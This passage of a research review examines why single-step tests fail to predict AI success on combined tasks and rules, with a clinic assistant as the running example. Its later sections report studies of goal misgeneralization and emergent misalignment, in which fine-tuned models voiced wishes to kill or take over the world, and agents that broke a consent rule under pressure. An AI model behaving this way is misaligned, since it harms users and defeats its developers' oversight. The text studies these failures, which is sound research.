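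The accurate method requires testing prompts with as many instructions as the case being forecast. It can still predict success on untested combinations of that many instructions, but Harada and colleagues found that a simple regression on the number of instructions does nearly as well. The regression can also predict success for slightly more instructions than it was fitted on. Fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions, it missed the success rate for ten by 3 points, but fitted on up to five, it missed by 15. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and those that reason at length before answering did better. However, the instructions in these tests never conflicted, while the clinic's rules can.

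When steps follow one another, success on a later step can also depend on how many steps came before it and whether they were done correctly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then showed them one word per turn and had them add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, whereas a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have given 86%. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even when the history was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by their own earlier errors.

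AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, show a similar pattern. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), in repeated runs of the same model on the same task, a call that left the expected path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. But agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. In the paper's simple mathematical model, which uses illustrative numbers, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent catches and repairs a mistake.

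Multiplying success rates on the parts can also give a prediction that is far too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on individual subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of them. The subtasks involve requests to web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Multiplication was almost exactly right for chains of two, but for chains of 20 it predicted a success rate of 41.4%, while the models achieved 74.4%. These figures exclude two groups of tasks in which no model passed some of the longer chains. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%, but also changes the set of tasks.

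Wan and colleagues suggest two causes. A model that succeeds on the early subtasks in a chain tends to succeed on the later ones, which moves the result toward the upper limit in the table. The grading also checks only the final subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so a model can pass without completing every subtask. The second cause is probably important, because the typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 calls. If so, part of the error comes from using too large an N, since the models needed to complete fewer subtasks than the chain contained.

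*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding, or multiplying the success rates of the steps as if they were independent, as a useful null model but not a confirmed law. That seems right, because we can't tell from single-step rates whether their product will be higher or lower than the actual success rate on the whole task.

### A bound that includes coverage

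He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, derive a bound that doesn't require independence and depends on which situations the single-step cases contain. They represent a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two nodes means the later step needs the earlier step's output. For example, to build a search tree (a branching structure that keeps numbers in order) from 1, 2 and 3, a model makes three insertions, each into the tree the previous one produced.

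The graphs have three levels of difficulty. A single-skill chain repeats one skill, so it is hard mostly because of its length. A multi-skill chain mixes skills, such as insertions and deletions, so the model must also pass the output of one skill to a different one. In a branch-merge graph, one result may feed several later steps, and one step may need several earlier results. The model has to choose which branch to work on next and retrieve results from much further back.

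The bound applies to all three levels, as long as the single-step cases include every situation that can arise in the combined task:

Pr(failure on the combined task) ≤ C × (average error on single steps)

A situation here means the skills that the model could correctly use next, together with their exact inputs. Each situation's ratio is its expected number of appearances in one combined task, counting only steps that no earlier mistake has affected, divided by its share of the single-step cases. C is the largest of these ratios. He and colleagues define the shares for single-step training data, but the algebra is the same for single-step tests, which are what a forecaster has.

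If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first mistake, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. That sum equals each situation's number of appearances times its error rate, added up over all situations. By the definition of C, a situation's number of appearances is at most C times its share of the single-step cases. The chance of failure is therefore at most C times the average single-step error.

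C is at least N, the number of steps. The appearances add up to N and the shares add up to 1, so the ratio of appearances to share must be at least N for some situation. C equals N only when the single-step cases contain every situation in the same proportions as the combined task. In that case, a 1% error rate on single steps guarantees at most a 10% chance of failure over ten steps, which matches the table's lowest possible success rate of 90%.

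Now suppose that one situation makes up half the steps of a ten-step task but only 1% of the single-step tests. It appears five times per task, and 5 divided by 0.01 is 500. If the other situations are in proportion, C is 500, and an average error of 1% gives a bound of 5 on the probability of failure, which guarantees nothing. Every combined task could fail, because a system that always fails in that one situation and never fails elsewhere would still score 99% on the single-step tests. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, the developer would need a single-step error below 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

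He and colleagues prove that any guarantee based on single-step accuracy alone must depend on length in this way. In their example, the combined task is to insert the numbers 1 to T into an empty list in order, and the model makes every insertion correctly except the last. If the single-step cases contain each insertion equally often, the model's single-step error is 1/T, which shrinks as T grows, but it fails the combined task every time. With T = 100, the model is 99% accurate on single steps, so the product rule would predict a 37% success rate on the combined task.

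### Why perfect single-step accuracy isn't enough

Under the formula, zero error on single steps means zero failures on the combined task for any finite C, provided every situation in the combined task also appears among the single steps. If a situation is missing, its share of the single steps is zero, C has no finite value, and the model could do anything in that situation without affecting its single-step score.

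In branch-merge graphs, adding more single-step cases can't close this gap. When two branches are ready, the model has to choose one of them, and a case with only one step never includes that choice. The clinic's single-rule tests have a similar gap. They don't test how the assistant chooses which rule to act on first, as it has to with the sister's text.

Like the product rule, the bound assumes that a model errs no more often in a given situation within a combined task than alone. He et al. acknowledge that this makes their guarantee optimistic. The assumption clearly fails for the line-length instruction that Gemini followed 99% of the time alone, and language models often fail to combine skills that they have separately.

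A perfect score on a finite test does not prove perfect accuracy. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 tests, so passing them all does not rule out the error in the worked case.

### Training on steps and training on whole tasks

He and colleagues also tested whether training on single operations prepares a model for combined tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each problem and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded only correct final answers. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, they trained one copy on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. The operations were insertions and deletions in five standard data structures, including lists and search trees. The training problems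 had lengths of 5 to 10 and the test problems had lengths up to 30, where length is the starting size of the structure and, for sequences, also the number of operations.

Skills transferred mainly from sequences to single operations. The copy trained on sequences improved on sequences and did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. The copy trained on single operations gained only slightly on sequences of insertions, and little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. He et al. found the same on mixed sequences with two other open models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sequences that switched between skills more often were harder, and the copy trained on single operations stayed close to the untrained model however often the sequences switched.

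The difference was greatest for the branch-merge task, which was to build a tree of summaries of ever larger stretches of a list. All versions of the model, including the untrained one, were nearly perfect on the separate steps. But on whole trees, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps quickly fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

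A training problem with ten operations exercises the skills ten times, so equal numbers of training steps may not mean equal practice. This might explain some of the gap on the chains, but it can't easily explain the result on the trees, because the model hardly needed more practice on the parts.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model that succeeds on combined tasks to succeed on single steps. If a mistake on the first step always makes the final answer wrong, the model can't fail on the first step more often than it fails on the whole task. This limit on the error rate doesn't loosen as tasks get longer, but it applies only to situations that can occur as first steps.

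The gains from training on combined tasks held up when He and colleagues changed the shape of the trees or the density of the graphs in the test problems, but they were modest when a task required a skill that the training hadn't included. One such task was to build the same kind of search tree from a story about patients phoning to book appointments, which is arguably a smaller change than the clinic's assistant will face every day.

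In a pilot study, He and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that each need one call, and another on 300 that each need several. The copy trained on several calls did well on both kinds of request, but the other did well only on single calls. This is preliminary evidence from 300 test requests. It also involves a different sort of combination, because asking for the weather in several cities takes several calls but none needs another's result. The copy trained on single calls may just have learned to stop after one.

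### Rule-keeping measured one request at a time

The same arithmetic applies to rules, with requests in place of steps. Suppose the clinic's assistant keeps the privacy rule on 99% of test requests, each in a fresh conversation. By the product rule, it has about a 10% chance of breaking the rule at least once in ten requests and a 63% chance in a hundred. The assumption that failures can't be corrected holds for privacy, because the assistant can't take back the name of a drug once it has revealed it. The assumption may be too strict for warnings, since a warning one message late could still be in time.

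An estimate of how often an agent breaks rules has to account for its number of chances to break them, which varies between conversations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations. One agent had a rate of 48% over all its conversations but 63% over those it completed. Conversations that stalled early gave it fewer chances to break a policy, so the overall rate made it look more compliant than it was. *All Required, In Order* (2026), on dialogue systems in health care, argues that success on single turns rarely amounts to compliance over a whole encounter, where every required step has to happen in the right order.

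Violations within a conversation are also unlikely to be independent. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for habits such as flattery, found that Grok-4.7 violated at least one check on 32% of opening messages and in 39% of whole conversations. If its replies were independent, a two-reply conversation would contain a violation 54% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of conversations, but it suggests that violations cluster in certain conversations. For some models, results on opening messages also did not reliably predict results on whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages and eleventh on whole conversations.

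Dependence between turns can make an agent more or less likely to keep a rule. In the two-turn conversations of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the user responded to the agent's first answer with a neutral request to double-check it. Agents that had kept the rule still kept it 80% to 100% of the time, and agents that had broken it often corrected themselves. The model GLM showed the reverse pattern, abandoning good answers and keeping bad ones after the same request.

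Coverage is probably the larger problem. In an experiment reported in *Concordat* (2026), a customer-service agent had to get an explicit yes before making any change. With cooperative customers, an agent running on Anthropic's Haiku model kept this rule in all 50 tasks. When customers pressured it, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent running on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. If only 1% of Haiku's tests had included pressure, it would have kept the rule in about 99.8% of all its tests.

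In a ten-message conversation, half the messages might come from a relative who keeps asking what else the patient takes. If such messages make up 1% of the clinic's single-request tests, C is again 500, and a 99% pass rate guarantees nothing about that conversation. Raising their share of the tests to half would lower C to 10, the smallest value possible for ten messages. But the developer can do this only for situations that someone has thought of, so the developer also has to work out which combinations to test.

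## Language models asked to combine skills they have separately

A model can correctly state that the landmark Taq-i Kisra is in Iraq and that the capital of Iraq is Baghdad, yet answer wrongly when asked for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this failure in 2022 by testing the GPT-3 family of models on two-step recall questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They defined the *compositionality gap* as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose steps it gets right separately. Researchers call each step a hop and the answer to the first hop (Iraq in the example above) the bridge.

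When a model has answered every single-hop part of a question correctly, the product rule predicts that it will also answer the full question correctly. Failures on the full question therefore come from combining the parts, except where the model guessed a single hop correctly by luck.

### Two facts and one question

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on 18 tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year or from a word to the Spanish for its opposite. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. When Llama 3 with three billion parameters had solved every step of an item separately, it still failed on the combination between 20% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of items on which it solved every step had no correlation with the share on which it also solved the combination,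 so ranking the tasks by how well this model knew the parts would not have helped predict which combinations would work.

Larger models had smaller gaps. On four of the tasks taken together, the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models (1 and 405 billion parameters) and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the gap did not improve between Llama's 70-billion model and the 405-billion version trained to follow instructions. Written-out reasoning also narrowed the gap, which was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, but Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that they can't say what caused this improvement because o4-mini is proprietary.

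Part of the difficulty seems to come from the order of a network's layers. According to the research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the lower layers find the bridge (the answer to the first hop), the upper layers use it to look up the second fact, and the second lookup is the less reliable step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar evidence that upper layers often don't use a bridge the model has correctly retrieved. The errors in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) fit this account. Three models of one to two billion parameters each missed at most one of 40 single-hop questions but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined ones. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge itself, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

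A model can also answer a combined question without using the intermediate answer. When Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal activations of the small Llama model, they could see a word's opposite appear before the Spanish translation of that opposite. They found no trace of the director when the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director. Which route the model took was only weakly related to its accuracy. A correct answer may therefore reflect a direct association between the film and the year, which would help little with a film the model knows less about.

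*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts, to rule out associations the models had already learned. The models could combine two invented facts if they wrote out their reasoning, but not if they had to answer directly. They could answer directly when one of the facts was something they already knew, or when the two invented facts had appeared together. The paper also warns that an artificial setup can itself produce failures. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models of several sizes that recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-hop questions about a held-out group, even after fine-tuning that included two-hop questions. The paper attributes this failure to the models' original training, not their size.

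### Answering at once and reasoning first in 2026

The strongest recent models can chain more facts without writing anything down. In September 2026, Subramani posted an informal comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the forum LessWrong. The test had 24 questions, and each model answered every one at least 20 times under instructions not to reason first. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one a certain airport is named after. The versions differed in how they identified the airport:

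| The airport serves... | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra scored far higher than Sol, but its score fell from 100% to 20% as the question grew to require three more facts. A tester who had stopped at the Belgrade question would have missed this drop. These figures don't measure the compositionality gap, because Subramani didn't systematically test the single hops and chose these questions as especially instructive.

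Models also struggle with long chains when they can use software tools. *VAKRA* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model has to use the result of one tool call to choose the next. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains lengthened. A policy on tool use made some of the questions unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 2.4% of these correctly, apparently because it forced an answer instead of recognizing that the policy ruled one out. The clinic's instruction about medication raises a similar problem.

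In *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026), GPT-5.5 with reasoning and tools solved only 43.3% of problems that each join two to thirteen subproblems. But the benchmark has just 30 problems. Swayne made them harder whenever the models succeeded, encoded and padded some of the prompts, and gave no scores for the subproblems alone, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from combining subproblems.

A clinic might turn off written-out reasoning in its phone assistant so that it answers callers without a pause. Good results with reasoning turned on would then be weak evidence of how well the assistant would handle calls, as with the different prompting methods on SCAN.

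### Two learned skills in one call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested skills that the researchers had trained themselves, so they knew how the model had acquired them. Each skill was a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 learned vectors that goes into the model's input where words would normally go. The model's weights stayed frozen. One block might teach the model to move the first digit of a number to the end, and another to swap neighboring digits. Applied in that order, they turn 26647378 into 66473782 and then into 66747328. Other blocks taught small edits to a customer record, such as doubling the total.

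The researchers always told the model which skills to apply and in what order. With both blocks in one prompt, mean accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6% across four models on the digit tasks and three on the records. With two calls, where the second skill worked on the written output of the first, it was between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% figure includes a training run in which one skill had failed, and without that run the low end is 98.1%. Two calls also give the model more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing down the intermediate result.

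The blocks could combine with operations that the model had learned earlier and that had appeared next to the blocks during their training, with a median accuracy of 100%. When blocks were trained next to other learned blocks, which were held fixed, median accuracy on those pairs reached 98.0% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 95.3% on one with 1.5 billion.

Then they replaced each partner with another block trained independently to do the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. With operations absent from this training, it was zero. The researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results and ran it with only one training recipe, so it needs repeating. Still, a drop of that size is hard to attribute to noise.

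When the researchers repaired a failed pair by adjusting one block on eight examples of the combined task, the pair improved, but the adjusted skill's median accuracy on its own fell to 23% or less. Rehearsing the original skill during the repair kept that accuracy at about 89% or more but took twice as many examples. Even successful repairs helped little with new partners. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, blocks repaired with many more examples reached 90.4% accuracy with the partners in the repair data and 10.4% with a partner left out of it, compared with 5.7% without repair.

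### What a behavior label leaves out

"Swaps neighboring digits" accurately describes both the original partner and its replacement. But the description covers only what a block does alone, and many blocks that fit it behave differently next to a partner. So tests of a single component also underdetermine how it will behave in combination.

Suppose the clinic's developer retrains the rule "warn of danger" on better examples, and the new version passes every single-rule test that the old one passed. The replacement test suggests that the developer should still rerun the tests that combine danger with privacy, because the old results may not apply to the new version even though the rule has the same name.

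The clinic's case is milder in one way, because its rules were trained into a single network, perhaps with examples of several rules mixed together. That is more like training each rule alongside the rules it will be combined with. The finding applies more directly to a company that collects skills made separately and loads the ones each task needs.

Skills written out in words combined better than soft prompts, at least in the largest model tested, which had seven billion parameters. The researchers gave the model a short document for each record edit, containing a procedure and two worked examples. When the two edits changed different fields of the record, a single call was nearly as accurate as two calls on 16 of 18 pairs. The edits still interfered with each other in all six pairs where their order mattered. The clinic's three rules all affect the same reply, so they are probably more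 like the pairs that failed.

### Skills and instructions in the prompt

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models could work out how to combine rules from a few examples in the prompt. The rules used made-up notation. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash after them meant swapping them. A prompt contained some examples of each rule and some that used both, followed by a new item that needed both.

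Adding combined examples to the prompt helped, but adding single-skill examples generally made the models worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per single skill rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to match the new item to whichever examples it resembled, mostly by the symbols, and then perform only that operation. This became more likely as the prompt included more examples of that operation. Adding intermediate steps to the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could attach a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewrote each single-skill example as a combined example with a step marked as missing. These were artificial tasks, but they give some reason to doubt that a prompt full of single-rule examples would prepare the clinic's assistant for the sister's text.

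Instructions in plain words can interfere too, as Gemini's line-length rule did with other style rules. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 instructions that a program could check. For each pair, it compared the rate at which a model followed both instructions to the product rule's estimate. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible. Of the rest, about 12% failed significantly more often than the rule predicted, but this figure is rough because it falls outside the paper's own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Among the failures, models never managed to combine "exactly 5 bullets" with a section on assumptions, though the two are compatible.

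Anand and Chattaraj emphasize that the pattern of conflicts recurs across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the correlations between models are only 0.23 to 0.28, so a list of one model's bad pairs would predict another's poorly. They also had a model rewrite the list of instructions before use, grouping related ones and stating which takes priority in a conflict. Across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate of following instructions by 11 percentage points. It made no reliable difference to Sonnet, the strongest of the three at following long lists.

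### Software that splits the task

When a model uses two skills in separate calls, software outside the model has to pass the result of the first call to the second. This software, called a *harness*, also decides what the model reads at each call. In the common design, the model rereads the whole history of its work at every step, so a long task gives it prompts unlike any in its training, even if each step is familiar.

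Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that keeps a task's material in a programming environment. The model writes short programs that cut the material into pieces, give each piece to a fresh call and collect the results. Each call can then receive a familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new. Zhang and colleagues trained an open 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, the model's scores on the long versions closely followed its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks in training, but much less of the gain carried over to the long ones.

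A harness helps only a model that can use it. Before any extra training, this harness lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight harder benchmarks from 22.6 to 15.3, but raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger model, from 30.5 to 46.1. After Zhang and colleagues trained the stronger model further on examples of good work inside the harness, its average reached 58.5.

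They also tested whether the trained model could do several tasks in a row. They picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in random sets of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. By the product rule, it should have completed about 90% of the sets, but it completed 55.2%, even with a second attempt allowed at each task. Choosing tasks that the model had already solved probably inflated the 97.5% a little, but not by enough to explain the difference. After the model was trained to solve one task and then hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. Hinting at this approach without the training lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

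The clinic could use the same idea. One call would read the patient's record and decide only whether the situation is urgent. A second call would write the reply without seeing the record, so it couldn't name a drug that appears only there, however the model tends to handle private information. But a person would have to decide in advance that urgency overrides the instruction to wait for the phone line, and the first call could still misjudge a headache described in Vietnamese. The developer would have to test the model and harness together.

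### From small open models to the strongest ones

Most of the worst results come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. The mean accuracy of 7.6% for two soft prompts does not estimate how GPT-6 Astra would perform. The replacement test used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper makes no claims about written-out reasoning, longer chains or deployed agents. Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024.

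Larger models have reduced these failures but not eliminated them. Sonnet 4.6 needed no help organizing its instructions, yet it followed only 60% of them when a prompt contained twenty. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random, and some contradicted one another. When answering directly, Astra can handle longer chains than Sol, but it also fails once they get long enough. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a stronger model to fail on longer or stranger combinations than a weak one, but not to predict where it will fail from small models' results or its own scores on single skills.

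Models may also fail to combine skills across languages. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions in a multilingual test after answering both sub-questions correctly. The clinic's assistant would face a similar task if a Vietnamese speaker asked about a record kept in English.

The small-model experiments supply a test procedure that works for models of any size. The developer can test each skill alone, then both in one call, then both in two calls with the intermediate result written down. If the assistant can recognize the danger and can write a discreet warning, but fails to do both at once, more training on either skill alone is unlikely to help much. Training on the two together might help, as might splitting the job into two calls. If the assistant also fails in two calls, the first thing to check is whether it understood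 the message.

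## Fine-tuning experiments where the data fit more than one rule

An assistant that combines its skills without error can still fail to warn the sister if all the warnings in its training went to patients and it learned "warn the patient" instead of "warn anyone who can act on it". Researchers have deliberately fine-tuned models on data that fit more than one rule to see which rule they follow when the rules give different answers.

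### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows what 500 such warnings can and can't settle. For two rules A and B, it gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds of A against B before training, and the one before it is the ratio of how probable each rule makes the data. If both rules predict the training replies equally well, that ratio is 1, and the odds after training equal the odds before it. An assistant that was three times as likely to end up with "warn the patient" as with the other rule is still three times as likely after 500 such examples, or 50,000.

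One example on which the two rules disagree can distinguish them, which those 50,000 can't. Suppose a model following either rule departs from it 1% of the time, and the developer adds a conversation in which a patient's brother gets the warning. That reply has a probability of 99% under "warn anyone who can act on it" and 1% under "warn the patient". The odds move from 3 to 1 in favor of the patient rule to 33 to 1 against it.

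The prior here stands for anything besides fit to the data that makes training settle on one rule, such as the network's design or what it learned earlier. Networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule when they train. For example, Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models got either all or none of the omitted cases right, depending on details such as depth.

### The wrong goal, pursued competently

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about goals with a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, the same behavior is best for both. If the goals diverge badly in some situation outside training, a training method that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training could produce one that pursues the unintended goal in that situation. This failure, in which an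 agent remains skillful but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

The lemma does not give the probability that training produces an agent with the unintended goal. It assumes the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training. Real methods favor some over others, so experiments are needed to estimate that probability.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well, and the two rules differ on code whose flaws the engineer can't spot. If the engineer makes errors with a learnable pattern, the second rule fits better, because a model scores best by reproducing those errors. The clinic would have the same problem if nurses rated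 the assistant's answers and regularly approved sending a Vietnamese speaker with a headache to the phone line.

The classic demonstrations used game-playing agents. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skillfully. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) collected further cases, including an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and lost points. Unlike these agents, large language models have knowledge from earlier training, and their developers can't list the rules that knowledge makes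 available.

### Insecure code and what followed

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the sort.

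Two control conditions narrow down the cause. A copy fine-tuned on secure code for the same kind of request did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough. A copy fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class did not become misaligned either, so flawed code alone wasn't enough. The misalignment depended on the assistant giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

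The size of the effect depends on which questions one counts. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% rate is the better starting point for forecasting answers to an arbitrary question.

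At least two rules fit the insecure code, a narrow one ("put flaws in code") and a broad one ("harm the person you are talking to"). A developer who expected fine-tuning to make the smallest change that fits the data would have predicted the narrow rule.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car repair. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. A model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on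 the proportion that was incorrect.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by personas, which are characters a model learned to imitate from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice about cars makes the model more likely to answer as a character who would give such advice, rather than teaching it anything new about cars. That character might also suggest robbing a bank.

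The main evidence in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The researchers looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, then raised or lowered each one. Ten of the 2.1 million features stood out, and one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

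Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes named a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

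In Bayesian terms, the persona would be a rule with a high prior. That fits the evidence, but steering a feature up and down shows only that it can produce the behavior, not why training raised that feature when a narrower change would have fitted the data as well.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with the assistant's identity. Among a million web documents, those most closely associated with the influential features were about villains and domination. The persona may therefore plausibly come from ordinary stories, but changing the pretraining data may not remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*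 (2026) cites an experiment with four versions of the pretraining data. Emergent misalignment appeared in all four, including the one that had produced the least misalignment before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes it as contested why narrow data generalizes so broadly.

If personas are the explanation, the effects of training on good conduct should spread too, and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) reports that they do. Unwanted spread could also be much milder than a plan to rob a bank. For example, many of the clinic's training conversations might show the assistant declining to discuss medication, which would fit an unhelpful assistant as well as a discreet one.

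### Replications and failures to replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein made the largest attempt to reproduce the insecure-code result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with ending the friendship, while the insecure copy described hunting the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected only if its insecure copy scored significantly worse than its secure copy.

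GPT-4o was affected. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both of two training runs that differed only in random seed. Three others were affected in only one run. Larger models showed stronger effects (correlation 0.67), though this depends on a handful of models above 200 billion parameters and on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

Other results fit this pattern fairly well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure code in all four models tested, and the two whose size is public have more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can be affected when the training data is bad advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the misaligned share of answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to about 41% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.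 Schreiber and Goldstein also compared code with reckless medical advice:

| | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Significant misalignment | 28% of runs | All 12 models |
| Share of the task learned before it appeared (average) | 93% | 39% |
| Cases avoidable by stopping early, with at least 90% of the task learned | 71% | None |

The difference is partly because their test asks about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of bad medical advice, so a model that gives reckless answers there may not have generalized very far. The more useful lesson for developers is that the distance between the training data and a new situation affects how likely the unwanted behavior is to appear there.

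The late onset of misalignment with insecure code is hard to explain under the Bayesian account, because further examples that fit two rules equally well shouldn't change the odds between them. Perhaps the broad rule fits slightly better, making the training answers more probable. Or gradient descent may drift toward the broad rule for reasons unrelated to fit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the training data as well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples, which weakly supports a difference in fit. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and lost about three-quarters of the misalignment.

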